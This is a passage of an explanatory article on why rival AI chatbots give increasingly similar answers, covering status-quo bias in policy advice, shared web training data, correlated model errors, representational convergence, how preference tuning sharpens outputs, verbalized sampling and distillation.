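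ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) compared how six chatbots respond to a policy when it is new and when it already exists. In one version of a scenario, a politician's aide is considering a rule that would pause wind turbines while birds migrate, losing 1% of the emissions that the turbines save. In the other version, the rule already exists and the aide asks whether to remove it. The experiment used both versions of 24 such scenarios, with losses from 1% to 100%, and collected 28,800 responses.

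The chatbots backed the plan about 70% of the time when it already existed and about 34% when it was new. The reported odds of support were 7.5 times higher for existing plans. The two percentages alone give an odds ratio of about 4.5 (0.70/0.30 is 2.33, and 0.34/0.66 is 0.52). The reported figure is probably higher because the researchers' statistical model compares similar scenarios with each other.

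Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation in responses, so switching developers would do little to remove the tendency to favour existing policy. That tendency may partly reflect a bias towards answering "no". In the turbine example, a chatbot that said "no" to both questions would reject the new pause and keep the old one. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes an earlier study in which models favoured "no" even when rewording the question made "yes" the equivalent choice. The same models were also more likely than people to recommend doing nothing.

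The Waterloo researchers found no strong sign of the tendency in advice about recipes or home heating. On policy questions, its political direction depends on the country. A chatbot that defends existing policy would support a carbon tax where one exists and oppose the same tax where it would be new. Rival models could therefore give matching advice without sharing any view of carbon taxes.

### Does neutrality make models more alike?

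Developers have started to measure their own models' political behaviour. OpenAI published *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* in October 2025, and Anthropic published a test of even-handedness the following month. The US government also pressured developers through a 2025 order on the AI systems it buys, part of the Trump administration's effort to require AI "free from ideological bias". In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall objected that the administration hadn't yet explained how to define or measure such bias, or how to avoid government censorship.

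If models wrote more neutrally, the gaps between their scores would shrink. Suppose two models score +1.2 and −0.4 on a proposal, a gap of 1.6. If both developers train their models to write more balanced text and each score halves, the gap falls to 0.8. But if every score halved, the correlation between the models' positions would not change. If all the Swedish models wrote as neutrally as GPT, they would seem to have converged even if none had changed which proposals it favoured.

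The models' wording might also converge. Harrison reports that when Westwood, Grimmer and Hall instructed models to be neutral, the answers more often contained words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex". Readers saw less slant in these answers and trusted them more. Hall warns that neutrality can also reinforce the status quo. If chatbots already favour existing policies, a neutrality target that concerns only left and right would not capture this preference.

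Greater similarity between models could still leave users better informed if the models are neutral, because each should then present both sides of an issue. Two models with the same political lean may present only one side. The benefit depends on which arguments the neutral answers include, since users won't learn of an objection to a policy if every model omits it, even when the answers sound balanced.

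Buyl and colleagues reject neutrality as a goal for regulation, because any definition of it reflects a political outlook and governments could abuse it. They want regulators to require developers to disclose design choices that affect a model's politics, and to prevent a few developers from dominating the market. Disclosure would help users even if all models gave similar answers, but protecting competition would help only if the answers differed. In the Swedish comparison, the answers from Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral were much the same.

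## Shared web text and shared mistakes

Perhaps the simplest explanation for why rival assistants resemble each other is that their developers trained them on much of the same text. If so, base models from different developers should resemble each other before any tuning, and they should share mistakes as well as correct answers. There is evidence for both predictions, but the evidence from base models is limited and partly contradictory.

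### What the training sets have in common

Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *OLMo* (2024) introduces an open model of the same name and describes Dolma, a training set built from public sources that large-scale developers commonly use. About 2.2 trillion of Dolma's roughly three trillion tokens come from Common Crawl.

Developers filter the archive differently, so the same raw pages can produce different training sets. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) compared several open collections and found that half of the unique documents in RedPajama came from C4, a filtered version of Common Crawl. Few documents appeared in more than two collections. Exact matching probably misses some shared pages, because two teams can store the same page in different formats.

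*Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) reports that two independently filtered collections, FineWeb-2 and HPLT 2.0, share 9.19 billion tokens of Turkish text. The overlap varies widely between pairs of collections. In Arabic, CulturaX shares 9.16 billion tokens with C4 but only 0.41 billion with ArabicWeb24.

Nobody outside the companies can make the same comparison for GPT, Claude and Gemini. *Dolma* (2024) describes developers as increasingly secretive about their training text. Meta, for example, documented how it assembled the data for its first Llama model but did not release the data. Even with complete disclosure, looking for shared documents would not be enough, because thousands of different pages compare time to a river. Two models could learn that metaphor from training sets with no documents in common.

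### Base models before tuning

Base models are awkward to compare because they continue text instead of answering questions. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) therefore gave three base models the start of a reply, "Sure! Happy to help. Here is a metaphor about", followed by the topic. Each model completed the reply 100 times for each of five topics. The table gives each model's most common image and how often the model used it.

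| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |

All three models had the same favourite metaphor for doubt, and likewise for language. For time, the percentages imply that a metaphor from OLMo would match one from Qwen in at least 65% of cases, but one from Llama in at most 24%. The models seem to share a set of metaphors but don't always prefer the same one.

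The wording of the prompt mattered too. When Fortier and colleagues left out the cheerful opening, Llama's images for time ranged from a rubber band to a worm. So the base model already had the preference for rivers and thieves, but showed it clearly only when the prompt was worded like an assistant's reply or listed some familiar metaphors. The researchers conclude that later training reveals and strengthens preferences that base models already have. They did not examine the training text, and a preliminary check suggested that how often an image appears in such text does not predict which image a model will favour.

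In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had 13 models invent multiple-choice questions about things that do not exist, such as the celestial event that heralds a sage's return in the "Zorban faith". The models then answered all the questions, including their own. In 54% of cases, they chose the option that the inventor had marked as correct, compared with 25% for guessing. The rate rose to 86% when the inventor had first written a paragraph about the imaginary concept, even though the answering model never saw the paragraph. In those questions the marked answer was often the longest, but this alone could not explain the result. The researchers tried 340 of the questions themselves and did much worse than the models.

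Base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did about as well as the tuned versions, so tuning was not necessary. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the pretraining text is the cause. But older base models such as GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, which had also learned from web text, scored close to chance. They may have been poor at multiple-choice questions. Or the newer models may have learned from text written by other models. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) points out that nobody can rule this out for recent base models.

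### Correcting for chance

Two models can agree on a right answer simply because it is correct, so a fair measure of similarity has to discount the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. The general form is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 64 questions and both wrong on 4, so the expected agreement is 0.68. Suppose they are actually both right on 72 and both wrong on 12. The observed agreement is 0.84, and

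κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5

The models reached half of the agreement possible beyond chance. This measure, called error consistency, counts two wrong answers as agreement even if they are different. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposed a stricter measure called CAPA, which counts only identical answers as agreement.

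If each question in the example has four options, unrelated wrong answers will match a third of the time, and the expected agreement falls to 0.64 + 0.04/3 ≈ 0.653. If the models give the same wrong answer on 9 of the 12 questions that both get wrong, the observed agreement is 0.81 and κ is about 0.45. If their wrong answers match on only 4 of the 12, κ is about 0.31.

CAPA also uses the probabilities p_i and q_i that the two models give each option i. It calculates their agreement on a question as Σ p_i q_i, the same formula as for matching one-word answers. This avoids treating two models as opposites when one gives an option 51% and the other 49%.

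### Capability and similarity

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both sets. It was only slightly higher on the hardest questions, so question difficulty did not explain the trend.

The rise was steeper among tuned models than among base models. The CAPA score between the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Falcon3 7B, from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, was only 0.04, while the score between the tuned versions was 0.17. For Falcon3 and Mistral 7B, the score rose from 0.02 to 0.16. This seems to be evidence against shared web text as the main cause, because base models from different developers made nearly independent mistakes.

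However, CAPA gives low scores to models that are unsure. Two identical models that always split their probability evenly between two options have an observed agreement of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Their expected agreement is also 0.5, so κ is 0. If base models are less certain than tuned ones, they could lean towards the same mistakes and still score near zero. The low scores therefore don't contradict the common images that Fortier and colleagues found.

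### What predicts a shared mistake

The largest comparison of wrong answers is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, in which Elliot Kim and colleagues used data from two public leaderboards. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42.3% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the figures were 60% and 33.3%.

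The researchers then estimated how much various features of a pair of models affected their agreement on wrong answers. On Hugging Face, having the same developer added 6.6 percentage points, and having the same architecture added 7.6. On HELM, the same developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. For two HELM models from different developers, the fitted agreement is about 60% if both have average accuracy and 74% if both are one standard deviation above average. In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and more accurate pairs again had more similar errors.

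Some models that appear separate may have undisclosed ties. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Shared web text alone is unlikely to produce such a close match.

Random choice is too low a baseline for matching wrong answers when one wrong option is especially tempting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead calculates the baseline from how often other models give matching wrong answers to the same question. This accounts for tempting options, but it also subtracts any mistake that all the models learned from the same text. The method can therefore identify unusually similar pairs, but it can't measure how much of the general agreement comes from shared data.

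Numerical estimates avoid the problem of tempting options because the model has to produce its own answer. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. Errors from different models had a correlation of 0.591. With n estimates and a correlation of r between their errors, the equivalent number of independent estimates is

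n / [1 + (n − 1)r] = 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.591) ≈ 1.65

Thirty estimates from different models were therefore worth fewer than two independent ones. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than models from different families, which suggests that whatever they had in common extended beyond any one developer. Family did matter in *Hidden Clones* (2026), which tested 17 models that work with both images and text. The correlation between models' results was 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them, though some of the correlation comes from questions that are hard for any model.

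The correlation was even higher for forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The human figure comes from earlier research, so the questions were probably not comparable. Surprising events also make all forecasters wrong in the same direction, whatever they have read.

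### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The link with accuracy suggests that better models may also agree because they are describing the same world. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Text and pictures correspond to the shadows.

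Their argument has three parts. Fewer internal representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training a model on more tasks narrows the options. Larger networks are more likely to find the best of those that remain. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, which narrows the options further.

The mathematical version imagines a world made of separate events, in which every picture or sentence preserves all the information about its event. Huh and colleagues show that a certain kind of model would then learn to measure the similarity of two observations a and b as

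K(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. K is high when a and b occur together more often than chance would predict. A model that learned from pictures and one that learned from text should arrive at the same K, because the underlying events are the same. The proof applies only to the idealized case, because real captions leave out much of what a picture shows.

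To test the idea, the researchers gave pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models. For each item, they found its nearest neighbours inside each model and calculated the share that the two models had in common. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with vision models. But the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1, and the researchers leave open whether that is strong or weak agreement.

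Part of the reported convergence was an artefact of network size. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out that very wide networks can score well on some similarity measures even when their representations are unrelated. Deep networks also give researchers more layers to compare, and so more chances to find a good match. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that captions no longer matched their pictures, and counted only similarity above the level in the shuffled data.

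After this correction, most of the convergence in the overall arrangement of items disappeared. The overlap between neighbours remained, but the distances to those neighbours did not match. A picture model and a text model may both place a cat near a dog, but at different distances. Two unrelated models would by chance share a fraction k/(n − 1) of their k nearest neighbours among n items, or 1% for 10 neighbours among 1,001 items. A score of 0.16 on such a test would be well above chance but far from a common model of reality.

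*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) found similar relations between concepts in 23 base models from six families, so tuning can't be the only cause of this internal resemblance. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), a paper by philosophers, accepts that representations align but argues that there is no good reason to conclude that they are approaching an underlying reality.

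### Same text or same world?

Language models may agree because they learned from the same texts, or because different texts describe the same world. Researchers could test this by training otherwise identical models on separate collections of text about the same subjects. These models should be nearly as similar as models trained on a single collection if the shared world explains the agreement, and less similar if shared texts do. Researchers could also plant the same false claim in two of the collections and check whether only the models trained on those two repeat it. Shared factual mistakes already favour the shared-text explanation somewhat, because an accurate picture of the world would not contain them.

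*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) included models that had the same training data and design and differed only in the random numbers used during training. Their disagreement about the next token shrank roughly in proportion to N^(−γ), where N is the number of parameters and γ was between 0.08 and 0.20. Two such models would disagree 17% to 37% less if both were ten times larger. Larger models can become more alike even when the data stay the same, so the link between capability and similarity does not by itself show that developers' training sets are converging.

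Comparing models by country is a weaker test of whether shared text explains their agreement. In Nakayashiki and Watanabe's sentence-ranking test, two models shared 2.8 more sentences than expected, compared with 0.6 for two human readers. Models from different countries agreed slightly more than models from the same country. The researchers see this as evidence against the shared-text explanation, but it mainly counts against the idea that each country's models learn from a separate collection of text, since American and Chinese developers may well use the same web archive.

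Even a clear answer would leave questions of value open. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that no image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Text can convey it, but the web also contains arguments for censorship, and a good model of that text would have to predict arguments for both positions. The model could learn exactly how many people put loyalty before honesty, but that would not settle which one an assistant should recommend.

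*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) compares Llama 3.1 70B with another developer's Hermes 3.1, which has the same base model and differs only in its later training. Across 15 outcomes, the two models' preferences had a correlation of just 0.05. Llama's preferences were much closer to those of DeepSeek (0.60) and GPT (0.57), which do not share its base model. The comparison covers only one pair of models with a shared base and few outcomes, but it shows that two assistants can start from the same web text, and even the same parameters, and end up with almost unrelated preferences.

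## How preference tuning narrows answers

Later training can make two assistants with the same base model differ, as it did with Llama and Hermes. It can also make assistants with different base models more alike. Preference tuning is usually blamed for this convergence, because developers who ask people to choose between answers may all be measuring similar tastes. The theory explains how tuning can turn a mild preference among those people into a strong habit in the model. Experiments confirm that tuned models usually give less varied answers than base models, but much of that variety is often lost before preference tuning begins.

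### From ratings to a reward

The reward model learns from raters' choices between pairs of answers. It gives each answer y a score r(y), called its reward, on the assumption that a rater prefers answer a to answer b with probability

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(a) − r(b)]))

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time, and an answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins about 73% of the time.

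The next step changes the language model itself. Training for reward alone would leave it with only the top-scoring answer, so developers add a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before. Let π(y) be the probability of answer y before preference tuning and q(y) its probability afterwards. Developers look for the q that maximizes

Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) ln[q(y) / π(y)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when q equals π and grows as they move apart. β sets the size of the penalty. The best possible q is

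q(y) = π(y) exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, call this solution q*, rearrange the formula to express r(y) in terms of q*, and put the result back into the objective. It becomes β ln Z minus β times the divergence of q from q*. Nothing can change the first part, and the second is smallest when q is q*. Direct preference optimization aims for the same solution.

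Small differences in reward can have large effects when the penalty is weak. If one answer's reward is 0.1 higher than another's and the penalty weight β is 0.05, tuning multiplies its odds relative to the other by e², or about 7.4.

### Why a taste for the familiar sharpens a model

Psychologists have long known that people tend to like what they have met before, and that they judge easily read text to be truer and better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, worked out what happens if raters carry this habit into their choices. A base model has learned which text is typical, so they used its log-probability as a measure of familiarity and split the reward into two parts:

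r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π(y)

Here r_true is the answer's real quality and α is the weight that raters give to familiarity. Putting this into the formula for the tuned model turns the familiarity term into π(y) raised to the power α/β. Multiplying by the π(y) already there gives

q(y) ∝ π(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y) / β)

If α is above zero, so is α/β, and the exponent is greater than 1. Raising probabilities to this power makes the large ones larger and the small ones smaller, much as lowering the temperature does. The effect is strongest when many answers are equally good, because familiarity then determines which ones the model favors.

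Suppose a model compares time to a river half the time, to a thief 30% of the time and to a weaver 20% of the time, and that the three metaphors are equally good. If α is twice β, the exponent is 3. The cubes of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which add up to 0.160. Dividing each by that total gives new shares of about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. Two rival models with the original shares would choose the same metaphor 38% of the time (their collision probability). After both are tuned, they would do so about 64% of the time.

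### Sharpening and the shared favourite

The two models in that example grew more alike because both wrote most often about the same subject before tuning. Suppose the second model instead writes about the river 30% of the time, the thief 50% and the weaver 20%. The two models then match 34% of the time before tuning. Cubing each model's shares makes the first write mostly about the river and the second mostly about the thief, so they match only about 27% of the time. Each model repeats itself more, but a user who switches between them sees more variety than before.

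This result depends on whose sense of familiarity enters the reward. The derivation uses the probabilities of the model being tuned, but raters don't know those and respond to what is familiar to people. If the original shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 describe the raters' sense of familiarity, then tuning multiplies both models' shares by the squares of these numbers, and the river becomes the second model's most likely answer too.

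| Chance that the two models match | Before tuning | Each model's own familiarity | The raters' familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same favourite at the start | 38% | 64% | 64% |
| Different favourites at the start | 34% | 27% | 52% |

The last column is probably closer to practice. Developers usually start preference tuning from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning, so its probabilities differ from the base model's. If two developers hire raters with similar tastes, their reward models will give higher scores to the same metaphor, whichever one their language models used most often before.

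### Evidence that raters favour familiar text

To measure α, Zhang and colleagues used *HelpSteer* (2023), a collection of about 37,000 answers rated by people. They found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that raters had judged equally correct, and checked whether the more typical answer received the higher score for helpfulness. They measured typicality with two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, each with a standard error of about 0.07, so the result is very unlikely to be due to chance. An answer that was one standard deviation more typical than the other would be rated more helpful about 59% of the time.

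Equally correct answers can still differ in quality. *HelpSteer* also has scores for coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the paired answers could differ on all of these. A muddled answer is both less probable under a base model and less helpful, so some of the measured bias may be a reasonable dislike of muddled answers. All the raters were based in the United States, and raters elsewhere may find different things familiar.

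In four more collections, the preferred answer was the more probable one 54% to 62% of the time, depending on the collection and the base model. These comparisons did not control for correctness, so they are weaker evidence. In one collection, GPT-4, rather than people, chose the preferred answers.

The estimate of α is also hard to use in the formula, because Zhang and colleagues based it on the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For two 200-token answers, a weight of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to a weight of about 0.003 on the total. To reach an exponent of 3, β would then have to be about 0.0014. The ratings are good evidence that the bias exists, but they don't show how much sharpening it causes.

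More ratings would not remove the bias toward conventional answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve this bias, because the raters do prefer conventional answers.

### One score for divided raters

Preference tuning can narrow a model's answers even if raters don't care about familiarity. Suppose 25 raters compare two condolence messages, and 13 prefer the one that mentions faith and 12 prefer the other. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first message's reward is higher by ln(13/12), or about 0.08. If the language model was equally likely to write either message before tuning and β is 1, the tuned model writes the first one 52% of the time, matching the raters' split. If β is 0.05, it writes the first one about 83% of the time.

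Two developers who asked similar people and used the smaller β would both end up with this lopsided model. Their assistants would give the same message about 72% of the time, up from 50%, although the raters were almost evenly divided. A single score per answer shows which message more raters preferred, but not that nearly half of them preferred the other.

Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each answer or pair of answers to open-ended questions, then compared their ratings with scores from reward models and from language models acting as judges. The automatic scores matched the human ratings less closely when the raters disagreed, even when the answers were of similar overall quality. Developers therefore have the least reliable guide to what people want on contested questions, where narrowing matters most.

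### Comparing models stage by stage

*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an early test of these ideas from 2024, in which Robert Kirk and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models to summarize text, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning from human preferences. The second step reduced variety in both the wording and the meaning of the summaries.

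The most direct evidence on similarity between models, rather than variety within one, comes from Qiu and colleagues. They asked OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B (which is built on Llama 3.1 8B) the same 263 open-ended questions after each stage of training. The average embedding distance between the two models' answers was 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning. Preference tuning (direct preference optimization) cut it by almost a third, to 0.172, and reinforcement learning on checkable problems reduced it only slightly further, to 0.164.

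The models also became more similar in sentence-level matching and shared wording. This makes the result more convincing than the embedding trend across model generations, where sentence-level distance moved in the opposite direction. Some of the increase in similarity may still come from each model repeating itself more.

Most of the distinctive presentation habits among the 25 measures, such as opening with a stock phrase, appeared during supervised fine-tuning. Later stages made the two models differ more in their use of headings, stock openings and stock closings, but less in how many list items they used. Preference tuning made the answers more similar in content, but each model kept a recognizable style.

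Two models are a very small sample. The Allen Institute for AI produced both training pipelines and may have used similar prompts and comparisons in each, which would make the models more alike than tuning by two rival companies would. Qiu and colleagues treated the base models only as a rough reference, because those models responded sensibly only after being shown sample answers.

### The stage that costs the most variety

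Preference tuning does not always cause the largest loss of variety. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed three types of OLMo 3 7B model trained from the same base model. The Think model learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions written by only two other models. The Instruct model started from the fine-tuned Think model and then learned from a broader mix of examples. The RL-Zero models went straight to reinforcement learning, without supervised fine-tuning or preference tuning.

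The researchers collected 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, stories, mathematics and contested questions. They measured variety as the average embedding distance between answers from the same model. The table gives the change at each stage in percentage points, with the base model's variety set to 100%.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
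|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

The first figure for Instruct doesn't show that variety had partly recovered from a lower level. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model, which had only 38% of the base model's variety left, and the broader examples raised this to 62%. Preference tuning then removed more than a third of what remained. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to how varied a model's answers are before preference tuning. When the answers are nearly identical, the preferred and rejected ones are much alike and comparing them changes little, whereas more varied answers include rarer ones that tuning can suppress.

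Both versions ended up with about a third of the original variety, so the choice of examples affected when the loss happened more than its final size. The Think version's stories became more alike in their ideas, with embedding distance falling from 0.54 to 0.20, even though a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Variety fell by 78% on PRISM, a set of prompts about values and contested topics. The researchers could not tell which points of view had disappeared, since embedding distance does not identify them.

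A larger model lost variety in a similar pattern. Zhang and colleagues measured variety in poems by Tülu 3 70B and found 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference tuning. Preference tuning roughly halved the remaining variety, but about 70% of the total loss came earlier, during supervised fine-tuning. Rater bias cannot explain that earlier loss, because training had not yet used ratings.

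Supervised fine-tuning does not have to reduce variety either, unless the training examples are narrow. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that models can be more varied than the text they are meant to imitate, depending on the model and the data, and that fine-tuning can bring their variety closer to that of the text, whether it starts too high or too low. The chat format may also narrow answers. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that the hidden markers separating a user's message from the reply make answers to open-ended prompts more alike, even at high temperatures.

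### Simulated people

*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) also looked for narrowing in the associations behind the answers. One test involved choosing a colour to go with a word such as "chalk" or "obligation". People had earlier chosen a colour twice for each of 199 words. The models played 150 different people, some of them defined by a short description of age, home town and job, and also answered twice.

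The researchers compared how much a person's two colour choices for the same word differed with how much different people's choices differed. If a person's two colours for "chalk" are 10 units apart and other people's choices are on average 30 units away, the score is (30 − 10)/√2, or about 14. If both distances are 30, the score is zero however much the colours vary, because everyone is drawing from the same pool of colours. The human average was 15.82. The comparison applies the distinction between intra-model repetition and inter-model homogeneity to simulated people instead of models.

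A second test asked which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third, and used the answers to estimate whether people shared one idea of each. No model matched human variety on these tests, and models with preference tuning generally showed less variety than their counterparts without it. The ten models formed five pairs, all with 7 billion parameters. In four pairs, the preferences came from other models instead of people. Not all the pairs isolate preference tuning, since one compares Meta's raw Llama 2 with the finished chat version. The results therefore fit the theory but don't show how much of the loss of variety comes from ratings.

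### Variety among good answers

Much of the variety in a base model's answers is rubbish. Shypula and colleagues argue that only variety among acceptable answers is useful, and that preference tuning increases this kind of variety. They gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks that specified the input but not what the program should do with it, and collected 32 programs for each task. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input. Two valid programs counted as the same if they gave identical results on every test input, even if their code differed.

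One of their measures is the number of different working programs divided by the number of attempts. Suppose a base model writes 32 programs, and only 8 work, but each does something different. Its score is 8/32, or 0.25. If a tuned model also writes 32 programs, and 28 work but do only 14 different things, its score is 14/32, or about 0.44. The tuned model offers more useful variety per attempt, although half of its working programs are duplicates and none of the base model's are.

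Preference-tuned models scored higher than models with only supervised fine-tuning because far more of their programs were valid. Among the valid programs, though, the preference-tuned models produced more duplicates.

For stories, the researchers scored each pair by multiplying the two stories' quality scores and the difference between the stories, all rated by GPT-4.1 mini. Two stories with quality scores of 0.9 and a difference of 0.4 get 0.324, while two with quality scores of 0.5 and a difference of 0.7 get 0.175. Better stories can therefore raise the combined score even if they are more alike. The preference-tuned models again had higher combined scores, but their stories were more alike when quality was not counted.

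Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects on six tasks with checkable answers. For prompts with strict formatting rules, 83% of the loss in variety remained when they counted only correct answers. In mathematics the figure was 57% to 64%, and on one of two programming tests it was below 10%, so nearly all the loss there came from removing mistakes. For stories, which have no correct answers to count, Think and Instruct won over 97% of comparisons with the base model but kept little of its variety. RL-Zero kept nearly all of that variety but won only about half of its comparisons.

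Shypula and colleagues are right that a developer who wants many usable programs should prefer a tuned model. Their argument is a weaker response to the worry that rival assistants give similar answers. Nearly every answer users see from a leading assistant is already coherent, so the relevant comparison is between good answers, and their own results show more duplication among the good answers of tuned models.

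### Asking for several answers at once

If tuning has hidden a model's variety without destroying it, a different prompt may bring some of it back. Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for several answers with their probabilities, as in "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". A sharpened model gives its most typical joke when asked for one, but when asked for a set with probabilities, it gives the most typical set, which the researchers argue should resemble the spread of jokes in its original training text.

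Researchers asked one model several times for a story beginning "Without a goodbye". With ordinary prompting, three of its answers were about a woman, Elara, who vanishes and leaves a man, Liam, behind. With verbalized sampling, it wrote separate stories about an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, the last star going out, and a DJ collapsing behind the turntables.

Across poems, stories and jokes, the method increased embedding-based variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. With Tülu 3 70B it kept 66.8% of the base model's variety after preference tuning, compared with 23.8% for ordinary requests. The gain was 1.5 to 2 times as large for bigger models as for smaller ones, whose quality sometimes dropped. Human raters also compared pairs of answers, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

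| | One answer per request | A list | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for a list. Asking for probabilities as well mattered more for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) later found little benefit from the probabilities on simple questions with many valid answers. GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities within 100 answers when asked only for all the answers, and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters covered 92.4% and 93.8%, respectively.

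These experiments measured variety within one model, and restoring that variety would only partly reduce the similarity between competing models. In the example with rivers and thieves, fully undoing the sharpening would lower the match rate between two models that share a favourite from 64% to 38%, the rate before sharpening. When Zhang and colleagues asked for the names of US states, verbalized sampling moved the models' answers closer to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. A user would see more states from every model, but the models would all be moving toward the same mix of states.

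## Synthetic data and distillation

A developer can also make its model resemble a rival's by training on text the rival's model wrote, called synthetic data. Doing this to pass on a model's abilities or manner is called distillation. The source model is the teacher, and the model trained on its text is the student. A rival's text can reach a training set in three ways: web crawlers collect it, researchers publish sets of model answers that anyone can use for fine-tuning, and some developers question a rival's model at length, with or without permission. A model can pick up facts and style in any of these ways. It is harder to establish whether it also picks up values, and most of the evidence is indirect.

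### Machine-written text on the web

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek trained the base model of DeepSeek-V3 only on web pages and e-books, and that some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models. The base model may therefore have picked up knowledge from those models without anyone intending it.

Rival developers crawl the same web, so this route could affect all of them, including American companies. It may help explain why, in tests by Fortier and colleagues, Llama's base model switched to conventional metaphors when the prompt began like an assistant's reply.

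A web page of chatbot answers can contain facts, stock phrases, refusals and moral advice. A base model trained on that page learns to predict the chatbot's text as it does any other author's, and need not adopt the chatbot's opinions.

### Open sets of model answers

Fine-tuning on a published set of answers exposes a model to other models' output in a much more concentrated form. The Think version of OLMo 3, for example, learned from the solutions of just two other models. Two developers who use the same set have a teacher model in common, even if neither has dealt with that model's developer.

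In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on data from their own comparison with GPT-4o. Another model then rated Qwen's answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to GPT-4o's. On a set of general questions, Qwen scored 3.55 after one pass through the data and 4.22 after three. The researchers seem to have tested Qwen on questions it had trained on, so the result shows that it could imitate particular answers, but not that it had acquired GPT-4o's manner in general.

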